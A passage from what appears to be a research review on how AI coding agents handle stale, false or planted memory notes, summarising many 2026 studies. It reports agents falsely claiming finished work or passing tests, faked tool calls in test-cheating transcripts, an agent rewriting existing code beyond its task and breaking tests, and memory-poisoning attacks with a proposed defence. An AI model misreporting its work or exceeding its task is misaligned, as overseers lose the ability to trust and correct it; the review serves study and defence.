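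The order still needs a rule for time, or a client's request from January would override the same client's request from June. It also doesn't settle conflicts between two notes of the same rank. StateMem, from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), ranks standing rules above single instances, following the same idea as Gärdenfors's preference for general laws. It retires a fact only when something explicitly replaces it or it expires, and it recalculates derived values from current inputs.

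### Leaving the choice to a language model

A language model can read both notes and use information that a fixed rule ignores. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) prompts a model to decide whether a later memory changes the value of an earlier one. The model must answer no if the later memory only confirms the old value, or reports that a review is pending without giving a new value. For example, "We may raise the retry limit" would leave the old limit in place.

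Murshed compared systems that rely on a model's judgement, using 150 of the Wikidata facts. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 outdated statements as replaced, but by default its search ignored these marks. With the default search, 59.3% of the questions were answered correctly, compared with 89.3% when the search put valid statements first. The newer of the two Mem0 versions tested no longer judged updates, and 62.7% of the answers it produced were correct.

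ERASE, a published method that Murshed rebuilt, retrieves the five stored facts closest to a new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6 as the judge, 98.0% of the answers were correct. With the smaller Qwen model, 86.7% were correct, and the model deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts, the search no longer returned any version, old or new.

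*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters keep a conclusion for the right reasons. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After the model chose B, the user withdrew the statement that B had priority. The model should then have kept B if B also had the highest score, and changed its answer otherwise.

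| Task | Correct when the answer should stay | Correct when the answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Tracking a changing situation (bAbI) | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logical inference (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 42.3% |

All ten models had chosen the right candidate at first, so many dropped a correct conclusion because one of its two supports was gone. Writing out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 points on average across the four tasks, compared with 1.4 for a general request to be accurate. Training on a task helped much more, but little of the gain carried over to other tasks.

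These models are small, and stronger ones may do better. In the made-up project, the same mistake would be to treat the release script as unverified after K1 was revoked, even if it also had a valid signature from K2. The dependency network in the previous section avoids this mistake.

### N3 or N4, and N8 or the minutes

N3 dates from 30 November and N4 from 27 November. Suppose also that the client asked for five attempts in a call, and that the minutes of that call are older than N8.

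| Rule | N3 or N4 | N8 or the minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Last write, latest date, or supersession by subject and relation | Keeps N3, which is false | Keeps N8, which is false |
| Order of authority, with the client above agents' notes | Depends on whether status notes or plans rank higher | Keeps the minutes |
| A model that reads only the two notes | Could keep either | Keeps the minutes, if it recognises that N8 cites no source |
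| A model that also runs the tests | Keeps N4 | The tests don't help |

The recency rules fail on both pairs because they treat each conflict as an update, and in both cases the newer note was wrong.

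## What agents do with notes that are wrong

An agent can notice that a note is wrong, report the problem, and follow the note anyway. Rules for choosing between notes therefore help only if the agent acts on the note it keeps. Researchers have tested whether agents follow wrong notes mainly by giving them one, making the correct information available, and recording what they do.

### Instruction files that disagree with the code

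For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asks for one convention and the existing code uses another. For example, the file may ask for progress messages with "print" while every module uses Python's logging system. Each project came with a request for a new feature that required the model to resolve four or five such conflicts. The request didn't mention conventions. The file asked for each convention in some projects and the code used it in others, so a model's own preferences couldn't explain the results.

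Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) each did every task twice under two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all projects, told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where documentation and code disagree, and to list the disagreements in its final reply.

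| Agent | Extra sentence | Choices that followed the code | Runs that reported a conflict | Runs that rewrote existing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 |
| Codex CLI | No | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Codex CLI | Yes | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code. Claude Code found the conflict by itself in 79 of 80 runs, so a separate checker would have added almost no new information. The agent usually assumed the code was wrong. In one reply, it listed four modules that "go against CLAUDE.md".

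Codex CLI sometimes did more damage by rewriting existing code to match the file. In the 20 runs where it did this, it typically removed about 200 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

### Why the file wins, and when it should

Xu and Wu attribute this to how each text reaches the model. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md into a message before the task, with an instruction to follow it exactly. The code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file, as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't take control of an agent. The same ranking puts a stale line in CLAUDE.md above the code it once described.

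On this account, the extra sentence works because it is also an instruction, and it covers exactly this kind of disagreement. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because Xu and Wu varied only the sentence. They didn't test whether the file would lose its influence if the agent read it as ordinary tool output. They did find that an agent can follow the file without Claude Code's forceful wording, since Codex CLI adds nothing like it and followed the file even more often.

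Following a rule that disagrees with the code isn't always a mistake, because the team may have just adopted the rule. In these 40 projects, though, the file was always out of date, so following the code was always right.

In other projects, the sentence would lead agents to the wrong answer. One team in Ghimire and Damian's study was phasing out a user-interface library. An agent given the extra sentence would see the 74 remaining imports and might well add another. The sentence could also spread mistakes. If an agent ignores a correct rule in one session, the agent in the next session finds the bad code and copies it.

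The sentence shouldn't affect rules about how the agent works, such as "run the tests before you commit", because the code contains no conflicting convention. Xu and Wu suggest training models to check descriptions of the code against the code while still following such rules. Until then, a team that is unsure whether its notes or its code are outdated could keep only the second half of the sentence, so that agents list each disagreement and a person decides.

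### Commands and paths that no longer work

A stale convention never causes an error, because "print" still works, but a stale path fails as soon as an agent uses it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three stale lines from active public projects: a command for running tests in a folder that had moved, the location of a file, and the steps for adding a component. People had edited the instruction files 2, 13 and 4 times after the lines went stale, without correcting those lines.

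The researchers planted 22 small bugs in the projects and asked agents to fix them. They ran each task in three versions, with the stale line, a corrected line or no line. The agents were Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| What the line describes | Stale line | Line removed | Line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
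| Test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used a stale line when the task led them to it. They ran the tests at the end of every fix, so they used the stale test command in nearly every run. In the third case, no task needed the file, so the results don't show that stale locations are harmless.

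Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the file contained. But the stale test command often appeared to succeed when it had failed. The old folder was gone, so the command ran no tests and ended with an error. The agents had passed its output through a program that shows only the first or last few lines, and that program finished normally, so Claude Code recorded a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

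Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command) with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This was the only difference in effort the researchers detected, and it was no longer significant after they adjusted for the number of comparisons. Deleting the line didn't save Sonnet any work, because it then had to find out how to run the tests and again needed 7.8 calls. Mehtiyev and colleagues therefore recommend correcting a stale line rather than deleting it.

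Deleting a wrong note may help more when the note states a convention. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which agents always chose the better implementation when a written standard agreed with the code, chose it in 33% of cases when there was no standard, and never chose it when the standard prescribed something worse.

In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent found the right one, typically within two more calls. Only 21 final replies mentioned the problem, and none suggested correcting the instruction file. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would have read the same wrong line.

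Whether an agent reported the problem depended on when the agent encountered it. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually ran the stale command while checking its fix, and it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet ran the command earlier, while looking for the bug, and mentioned the folder in none of 20 runs. Haiku's final replies sometimes pointed out other outdated parts of a file, and often explained that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug. That is defensible, since nobody had asked for changes to the documentation.

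These are real stale lines, but there are only three of them, and the planted bugs were small. All the runs used models from one company. The results show that this can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary work.

### Two checks for six notes

In these experiments, the agent came across the correct information while working. In other cases it has to look for it, and it may not have time to check every note. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested which notes agents choose to check.

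The agent works for a software company and inherits six one-line notes from earlier sessions. One records that discounts brought in many customers but that too few of them renewed, so the company shouldn't repeat them. The procedure is:

1. The agent reads the notes and a description of the current situation, then names up to two notes to check.
2. An archive returns the original record behind each of those notes, along with any newer record that replaces it.
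3. A competitor cuts its prices again, which makes a discount tempting, and the agent chooses one of five actions.

In half of the runs, a newer record withdrew the warning about discounts because the renewal figure had been a mistake. The note still contained the warning, and the agent could learn of the correction only by using a check on that note.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked the discount note in 20.1% of runs, less often than the 33.3% expected from picking two notes at random. When Nakayashiki rewrote the note without the warning, they checked it in 66.9% of runs. They mostly checked notes that supported what they already planned to do.

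Where a newer record had withdrawn the warning, 77.3% of decisions (116 of 150) still followed the old note. After Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two checks with a check of the discount note, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. With ten other models, it rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

The agents therefore acted on the correction almost every time they saw it, unlike Claude Code with its stale instruction files. One likely reason is that the archive labelled the old record as superseded and the new one as current, whereas code that disagrees with an instruction file has no such label.

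Nakayashiki also varied the number of checks. The table combines runs where the warning was still valid with runs where it wasn't, because the agents couldn't tell them apart when they chose.

| Checks allowed | Runs in which the agent checked the discount note | Rate for a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Agents left the warning until last but didn't avoid it altogether, so the problem mostly disappears when checks are plentiful.

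Redirecting a check isn't a practical remedy, because it relied on Nakayashiki knowing which note was out of date. The benefit also depends on how often such notes go stale. When the warning was still valid, agents decided correctly in 149 of 150 runs without help. If one such note in 50 were stale, agents would decide correctly about 97.8% of the time when choosing their own checks and about 99.9% with the redirected check. Leaving a settled note unchecked is therefore often harmless, but the agent can't tell when it will lead to a wrong decision.

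### A date that didn't help and a sentence that did

Two other changes didn't require knowing the answer. The first was to show the date of the latest source record beside every note. Three of the six notes had a newer record, but only the newer record about discounts contradicted its note. The agents checked the discount note in 15.3% of runs with the dates visible and in 19.3% without them. The difference could be due to chance, and Nakayashiki calls the result inconclusive. The agents shifted their checks toward a note about the sign-up form, which its newer record only confirmed. The dates have the same weakness as freshness rules for files.

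The other change was a one-sentence rule to prefer notes that "state a limit or prohibition" on one of the actions under consideration. Nakayashiki tested it with six notes, three of which contained a limit. With two checks, the agents examined the outdated warning in 99.7% of runs, up from 10.0%. Correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150.

With only one check, the rule raised the rate from 0.3% to 43.7%. Choosing at random among the three notes with limits would give 33%, so the agents did only a little better than chance. A similar rule to prefer the oldest notes had no effect.

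The rule worked because the outdated note was also the one that ruled out the tempting action. It applies to notes that set limits, so it wouldn't help with N1 or N2, which are out of date but forbid nothing. N7 is closer to a limit because it gives a reason against using Redis. The rule might lead an agent about to move the queue to Redis to look up the load test first.

### Recognising a change and applying it

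Even an agent that has read the new information may keep working from the old. *STALE* separates these abilities with 400 invented scenarios about everyday life. In one, a user cycles to work every day and later mentions breaking a leg. The test then asks three kinds of question:

- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
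- Can you suggest a commute for this week?

The maintenance request assumes the old fact, so a good answer has to object to that assumption. The commute request mentions neither fact, so the agent has to take the injury into account without a reminder. The table gives accuracy averaged over two types of conflict, those about a single fact and those where a change in one fact undermines another.

| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the false assumption | Applies the change |
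|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

Gemini's overall score of 55.2% was the best for a model without a special memory. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the pattern matters for project records, because a user who asks an agent to "finish the retry code now that the client has approved it" makes the same kind of assumption.

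CUPMem is a prototype that settles conflicts when new information arrives. A language model decides whether to keep each older entry that might be affected, mark it stale, replace it or record that the current state is unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain in recognising changes and rejecting false assumptions. Even with CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini applied the change in only 37.5% of cases, so an accurate memory doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it when planning.

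Retrieval wasn't the main obstacle either. With LightMem, an existing memory system, searches returned the new information for 77.5% of the questions that mentioned the old fact. When the question assumed the old fact was still true, 99.0% of the answers were wrong even though the system had found the new information. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar failure with simpler facts. When a text contained both an old value and its replacement, a model answered 11 of 74 questions correctly. It correctly answered all 26 questions that had only one value.

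Agents also fail to look for changes that they could easily find. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models that could search the web. When asked directly whether a public figure was alive, the models were nearly always right if set to reason at length. When asked to recommend people for a future event, they often suggested someone who had recently died. Accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points, and in most of these failures the agent had never searched to see whether the person was still alive. The outdated facts came from the models' training, not from notes, but agents may be just as unlikely to search when a note presents a fact as settled.

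According to *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), agents tend to run into conflicting information early in a task but don't consistently follow it up. A prompt telling them to raise problems made them escalate more often, but they also solved fewer tasks in most of the combinations of agent and task that the researchers tested.

### Repairing the memory in advance

If agents handle contradictions in their notes poorly, a program could resolve them before the agent reads the notes. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tested this using Codex with GPT-5.5 on 60 sequences of three coding sessions. The first two sessions reveal information needed in the third, such as a reviewer's rule that exports must contain an exact marker. Hidden tests then check the code from the third session. Each sequence ran three times with each type of memory, giving 180 results per type.

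One memory was a log that stored the earlier information word for word. Another turned the sessions into structured notes with sources, repaired contradictions and suppressed stale entries. A hybrid used both. The hybrid passed 95 of 180 tasks and the log 89, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). In a later rerun, the hybrid passed 83 and the log 82. Singh stresses that this doesn't prove the two are equally good.

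Tests of contradiction repair alone are no more encouraging. The system that used structured notes without the log passed 80 tasks with contradiction repair and 88 without it. On tasks where a newer fact had replaced an older one, the log passed 13 of 21 and the hybrid passed 8. These groups are too small to show that repair does harm, but the results give no sign that it helps.

In six of the 60 sequences, an earlier session leaves behind an unsupported lesson, such as a false cause for a test that fails at random or a decision based on too little evidence. An agent with no memory passed all 18 runs of these sequences, so Singh excludes them as evidence that memory helps. They do show how much memory can hurt.

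| Memory | Passed, these 18 runs | Passed, the other 162 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 3 |
| Verbatim log | 0 | 89 |
| Structured notes | 18 | 62 |
| Hybrid | 9 | 86 |

With the log, the agent failed every task that it could have done without notes. With the structured notes, it avoided this but passed far fewer of the other tasks. The hybrid's small lead over the log comes entirely from the 18 runs, and it was three behind on the rest.

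A log has one advantage in Singh's tasks, because many of them require the agent to reproduce an arbitrary marker exactly, and a summary can easily lose it. The agent also can't work out the markers from the code, whereas in a real project it could often recover a forgotten convention by reading a few files. Nor could the agent run the project's tests, which are one of the usual ways to discover that a note is wrong.

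Constructed tasks also make a wrong note easier to expose. The researchers need to know the truth to score an answer, and in most of these experiments they put it somewhere the agent could reach, such as the code, an archive or a later conversation. N8 has no such source, so an agent that used both of its checks on N8 would find nothing to correct the note.

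## False notes that pass every check

According to note N8, the client wants retries to stop after three attempts. The note has the right fields, contradicts no other note and names no missing file, so it passes all the checks described so far. An agent may write a note like this by inventing or misremembering a claim, reporting work it didn't do, or giving a reason that no file can confirm. Someone may also plant one to influence a later session.

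### Claims that nobody made

An agent can write N8 without inventing the number. It may have suggested three attempts in a conversation, received no answer, and later saved the suggestion as the client's decision. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) looked for this mistake in the long-term memories of two personal agents. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86% to 100% were recorded as confirmed. *HaluMem* (2025), a test of memory systems, plants unacknowledged proposals in its conversations and counts how many each system leaves out of memory.

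Agents also distort things that people did say. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited 400 notes that two memory programs had written from long conversations. They compared each note with the passages it cited and with up to 12 other passages from before the note was written. They found no support for 17% to 21% of the notes, depending on the collection. In one conversation, a woman hopes to found a sports academy and, separately, has supportive friends. The program wrote that she "is actively building" the academy with their support. Both parts resemble something in the conversation, which makes the error easy to miss.

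Rewriting notes makes this worse. With one model, the share of notes that were wrong about whether something was planned, uncertain or done rose from 16% when the program first wrote them to 78% after four rounds of condensing. The set of notes changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

### Reports of work not done

N3 is the note that all tests pass, and a program can show that it is false by running them. A note such as "I reviewed every file for security problems" is harder to check, because a review may leave no trace in the project. Researchers have measured false reports in several ways.

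In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five tasks that required reviewing a set of files. They counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. They then compared the agent's report with the record of which files it had opened.

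*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failed customer-service tasks, where a database showed whether the agent had made the booking or refund. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from real coding sessions with the session logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions for problems that made a developer object. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes reviewed before merging).

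| Study | Cases counted | Share with a false or misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews in which the agent left a file unopened | 80.4% |
| Advani | Failed airline and retail tasks | 45% to 48% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports from real coding sessions | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Problems that developers objected to | 22.6% |
| Gong and colleagues | Pull requests written by agents | 1.7% |

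The rates differ mainly because the studies counted different things. Smyth and Advani counted only unfinished or failed work, where an agent has something to hide. Smyth and colleagues also designed their tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Their 80.4% includes reports that falsely claimed a complete review (52.8%) and reports that didn't mention the gap (27.5%). Runs with false claims missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file.

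Gong's 1.7% is low partly because the method is crude. A program compared the length of each description, the file types it mentioned and the kind of task with the actual changes. It can't detect a false "all tests pass", and in a hand-labelled sample it found only 55% of even the clear mismatches. People then classified 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong, and 45.4% of these claimed changes that the agent hadn't made.

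Yang's figure is probably the best guide to status notes, although it comes only from developers who publish their session logs. It counts any report with at least one claim that the log contradicts or doesn't support. Many of these reports describe real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated was unchanged. A later session that read "Done" would have no reason to check the pull request.

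### Reasons that no file records

N7 explains why the queue uses Postgres. Malo and Qiu point out that when a session ends, agents lose any reasons that exist only in the conversation. If the agent writes the wrong reason, checking the note against the project won't reveal the error, because the same code could follow from several reasons.

Among 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, Yang and colleagues found 25 that presented an unproven cause as established. One agent was investigating why an app played no sound, and a helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The final report stated as fact that the component's output contained no audio. The agent's replacement code compiled, but that didn't show what had caused the problem. A decision log with the entry "replaced the component because it outputs silence" would look just like N7.

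### Planted notes

Coding agents load instruction files as trusted guidance, so anyone who can change such a file can influence later sessions. Someone who plants a note can also format it correctly and make it agree with the other notes.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) cites two published attacks on agents' memories that succeeded in about 77% and at least 80% of attempts, and a third whose planted notes take effect only in later sessions. Results were weaker in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026), which tested whether malicious memory files made agents write insecure code. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages, while another agent, OpenCode, almost never did. Some agents recognised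 the file as an attack and still wrote vulnerable code.

Singh proposes limiting how far a note from a weak source can change what an agent believes. Each note gets a reliability *r* between 0 and 1, which is the lower of its source score and its wording score. Wording alone would be easy to exploit, because a language model gave planted notes in a confident style an average score of 0.96, and hedged ones 0.25. Taking the lower score means that confident wording can't raise a note's reliability above its source score.

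If there are two possible values, a note that supports one of them changes the odds in favour of that value as follows:

new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

Suppose there are four notes that the queue uses Postgres, each with *r* = 0.9. Starting from even odds, they make Postgres 9⁴, or 6,561, times as likely as the alternative. A planted note for the alternative with *r* = 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1, so fifty of them change nothing. At *r* = 0.6, each planted note multiplies the odds in favor of the alternative by 1.5, so 22 of them would outweigh the four good ones.

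In Singh's simulations, up to fifty planted notes from a source with *r* = 0.2 never displaced a value that four trusted notes supported. One planted note was enough to displace it when the newest note always won, and ten were enough when the majority won. But Singh assigned the trust levels in advance, and the defence failed completely when a trusted tool repeated the planted claim. Preventing that would require tracking each claim's origin through every tool, which Singh simulated but didn't build.

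The limit also blocks true corrections. When reliable corrections came from a source with a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%. Under the formula, a note from a source with a limit below 0.5 lowers the odds of the value it supports, even if that value is right.

### Why a check needs independent evidence

Passing a check is evidence for a note only if a false note is less likely to pass than a true one. In terms of odds:

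odds that the note is true after it passes = odds before × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false)

A check of form accepts N8 whether or not the client said it, so passing the check doesn't change the odds that the client did. The same is true of any check that compares N8 only with text that its author wrote from the same mistaken belief. A check can expose the mistake only if it uses something the author didn't write. Contradictions among the author's own notes are a partial exception, because they show that at least one note is false but not which.

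Suppose that after recording N8, an agent sets the retry limit to three in the code, writes a test that expects three attempts, and cites both in the note. The files exist, the cited lines support the note and the test passes. All of these checks would pass even if the client had asked for five attempts. GitHub's planted notes were easier to catch because their citations didn't support them.

Copies create a similar problem. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If ten independent sources agree, the odds that they are right are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 4 to 1. A program that counts notes can't distinguish these cases unless it also tracks where each note came from. For this reason, Liu and Zhao didn't count earlier notes from the same conversation as independent evidence.

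Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested an agent that relies on its own notes. The agent read eight records from its store, answered a question and added its answer as a new record, 150 times in a row. The store never deleted anything. When nine of the ten starting records were false, 47% of runs ended with mostly false records. After the researchers added a gate that admitted answers by majority agreement, the false share rose to about 99% with all five models. The gate did no harm when most of the starting records were true, so it favoured whichever side already had more records.

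When the same model writes and judges a note, the judge may miss an error because it makes the same mistake as the writer. *KEEPER* (2026) cites research showing that separate answers from one model often contain the same errors. Suppose a judge catches 80% of errors when its mistakes are independent of the writer's. If it shares half of the writer's misunderstandings and catches none of those, it catches only 40% of errors overall.

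Having a different model check the notes doesn't solve the problem if it relies on the writer's account. Advani found that judges rated agents as more successful when their messages sounded confident, whatever the database showed. None of the five judges, all now old models, did much better than chance. Independent evidence isn't always enough either. Even when Liu and Zhao gave three mid-sized models the original conversations, the models accepted 59% to 90% of the unsupported notes.

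### Origin and truth

A digital signature on N8 could prove which agent wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the client asked for three attempts. A link from N8 to "call with the client, 12 November" proves even less until someone opens the record of the call, which agents often don't do. Xiong and colleagues make this distinction in their system for returning agents, which requires a record of where each claim came from but doesn't treat that record as proof that the source was right.

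Knowing a note's origin helps only if some sources are more accurate than others and the reader knows which. When Chen and colleagues added source marks to the records in their experiment, the marks changed the outcome only if they correlated with truth. Singh's limit also relies on someone having ranked the sources correctly.

A note can be true even if the passages it cites don't adequately support it. In Liu and Zhao's audit, the cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the notes in one collection and 51.0% in the other. About 60% of those notes had support elsewhere in the conversation, so a program that rejected every badly cited note would discard many true ones.

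### Tests, logs and people

Projects can already settle some claims with independent evidence, by running tests, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and asking people.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a test | What the software does now, as in N1 and N3 | Reasons, wishes, past events and anything the test doesn't cover | Computing time, and writing a test that covers the claim |
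| A log that the agent can't edit | What the agent did and what its tools returned | Whether the work was good, and anything that happened outside the logged sessions | Storing whole sessions and having a strong model read them |
| Asking someone who knows | Wishes, agreements and reasons, as in N7 and N8 | Anything the person has forgotten or never knew | The person's time |

A test result is independent even if the agent wrote the test, because the agent doesn't decide whether the code passes. But the agent does decide what to test. In one of Yang's cases, an agent tested a plugin against a mock-up of the program it belonged to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung.

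Logs are the best evidence for claims about the agent's own work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that breaks a report into claims and compares each with the session log. They tested it on 2,356 claims.

| Method, both using GPT-6 Astra | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One question: are there any unfaithful claims in the report? | 79% | 60% |
| The detector, which follows a list of common kinds of false claim | 91% | 87% |

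These figures include only claims that people could judge true or false from the log. The researchers also examined a separate set of 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. They couldn't classify 56 of these because the records didn't show the state of the work.

A log is useful only if the agent can't write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that tried to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A log of what the tools returned would also be better evidence than a log of the agent's answers. The store in Chen's experiment never lost a record, but the records were the agent's own answers, so it preserved the agent's mistakes.

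People can settle claims that no program can, but only if they know the answer. A developer who reads N8 and clicks "approve" adds nothing unless they were on the call with the client. Reviewers also miss things. Maintainers merged 115 of the 406 pull requests that Gong's program flagged, although some of those flags were probably wrong.

Asking people also takes up their time. Yang and colleagues found that once a user had challenged a false report, sorting it out took another 4.3 messages from the user on average, and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes the time the user spent reading and thinking. In the few cases where Tang and colleagues could see a problem being resolved, the agent corrected itself without prompting only 3% of the time.

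Agents may report more honestly when someone else can check the result. In Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could see whether the fix had worked, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. This was a single kind of task, so other differences may explain the low rate.

If a project can confirm only a few records, it helps to confirm them early. Chen and colleagues added 15 true records to stores that started out mostly false. False records ended up the majority in 20% of runs when the true ones came at the start, 33% when they were spread out, and 40% when they came at the end. A larger set of runs ranked the three timings in the same order. Most of these runs picked records at random, whereas real memory systems search for similar ones, so the percentages may not carry over. The best time to ask the client about N8 is before later sessions write code, tests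 and more notes that agree with it.
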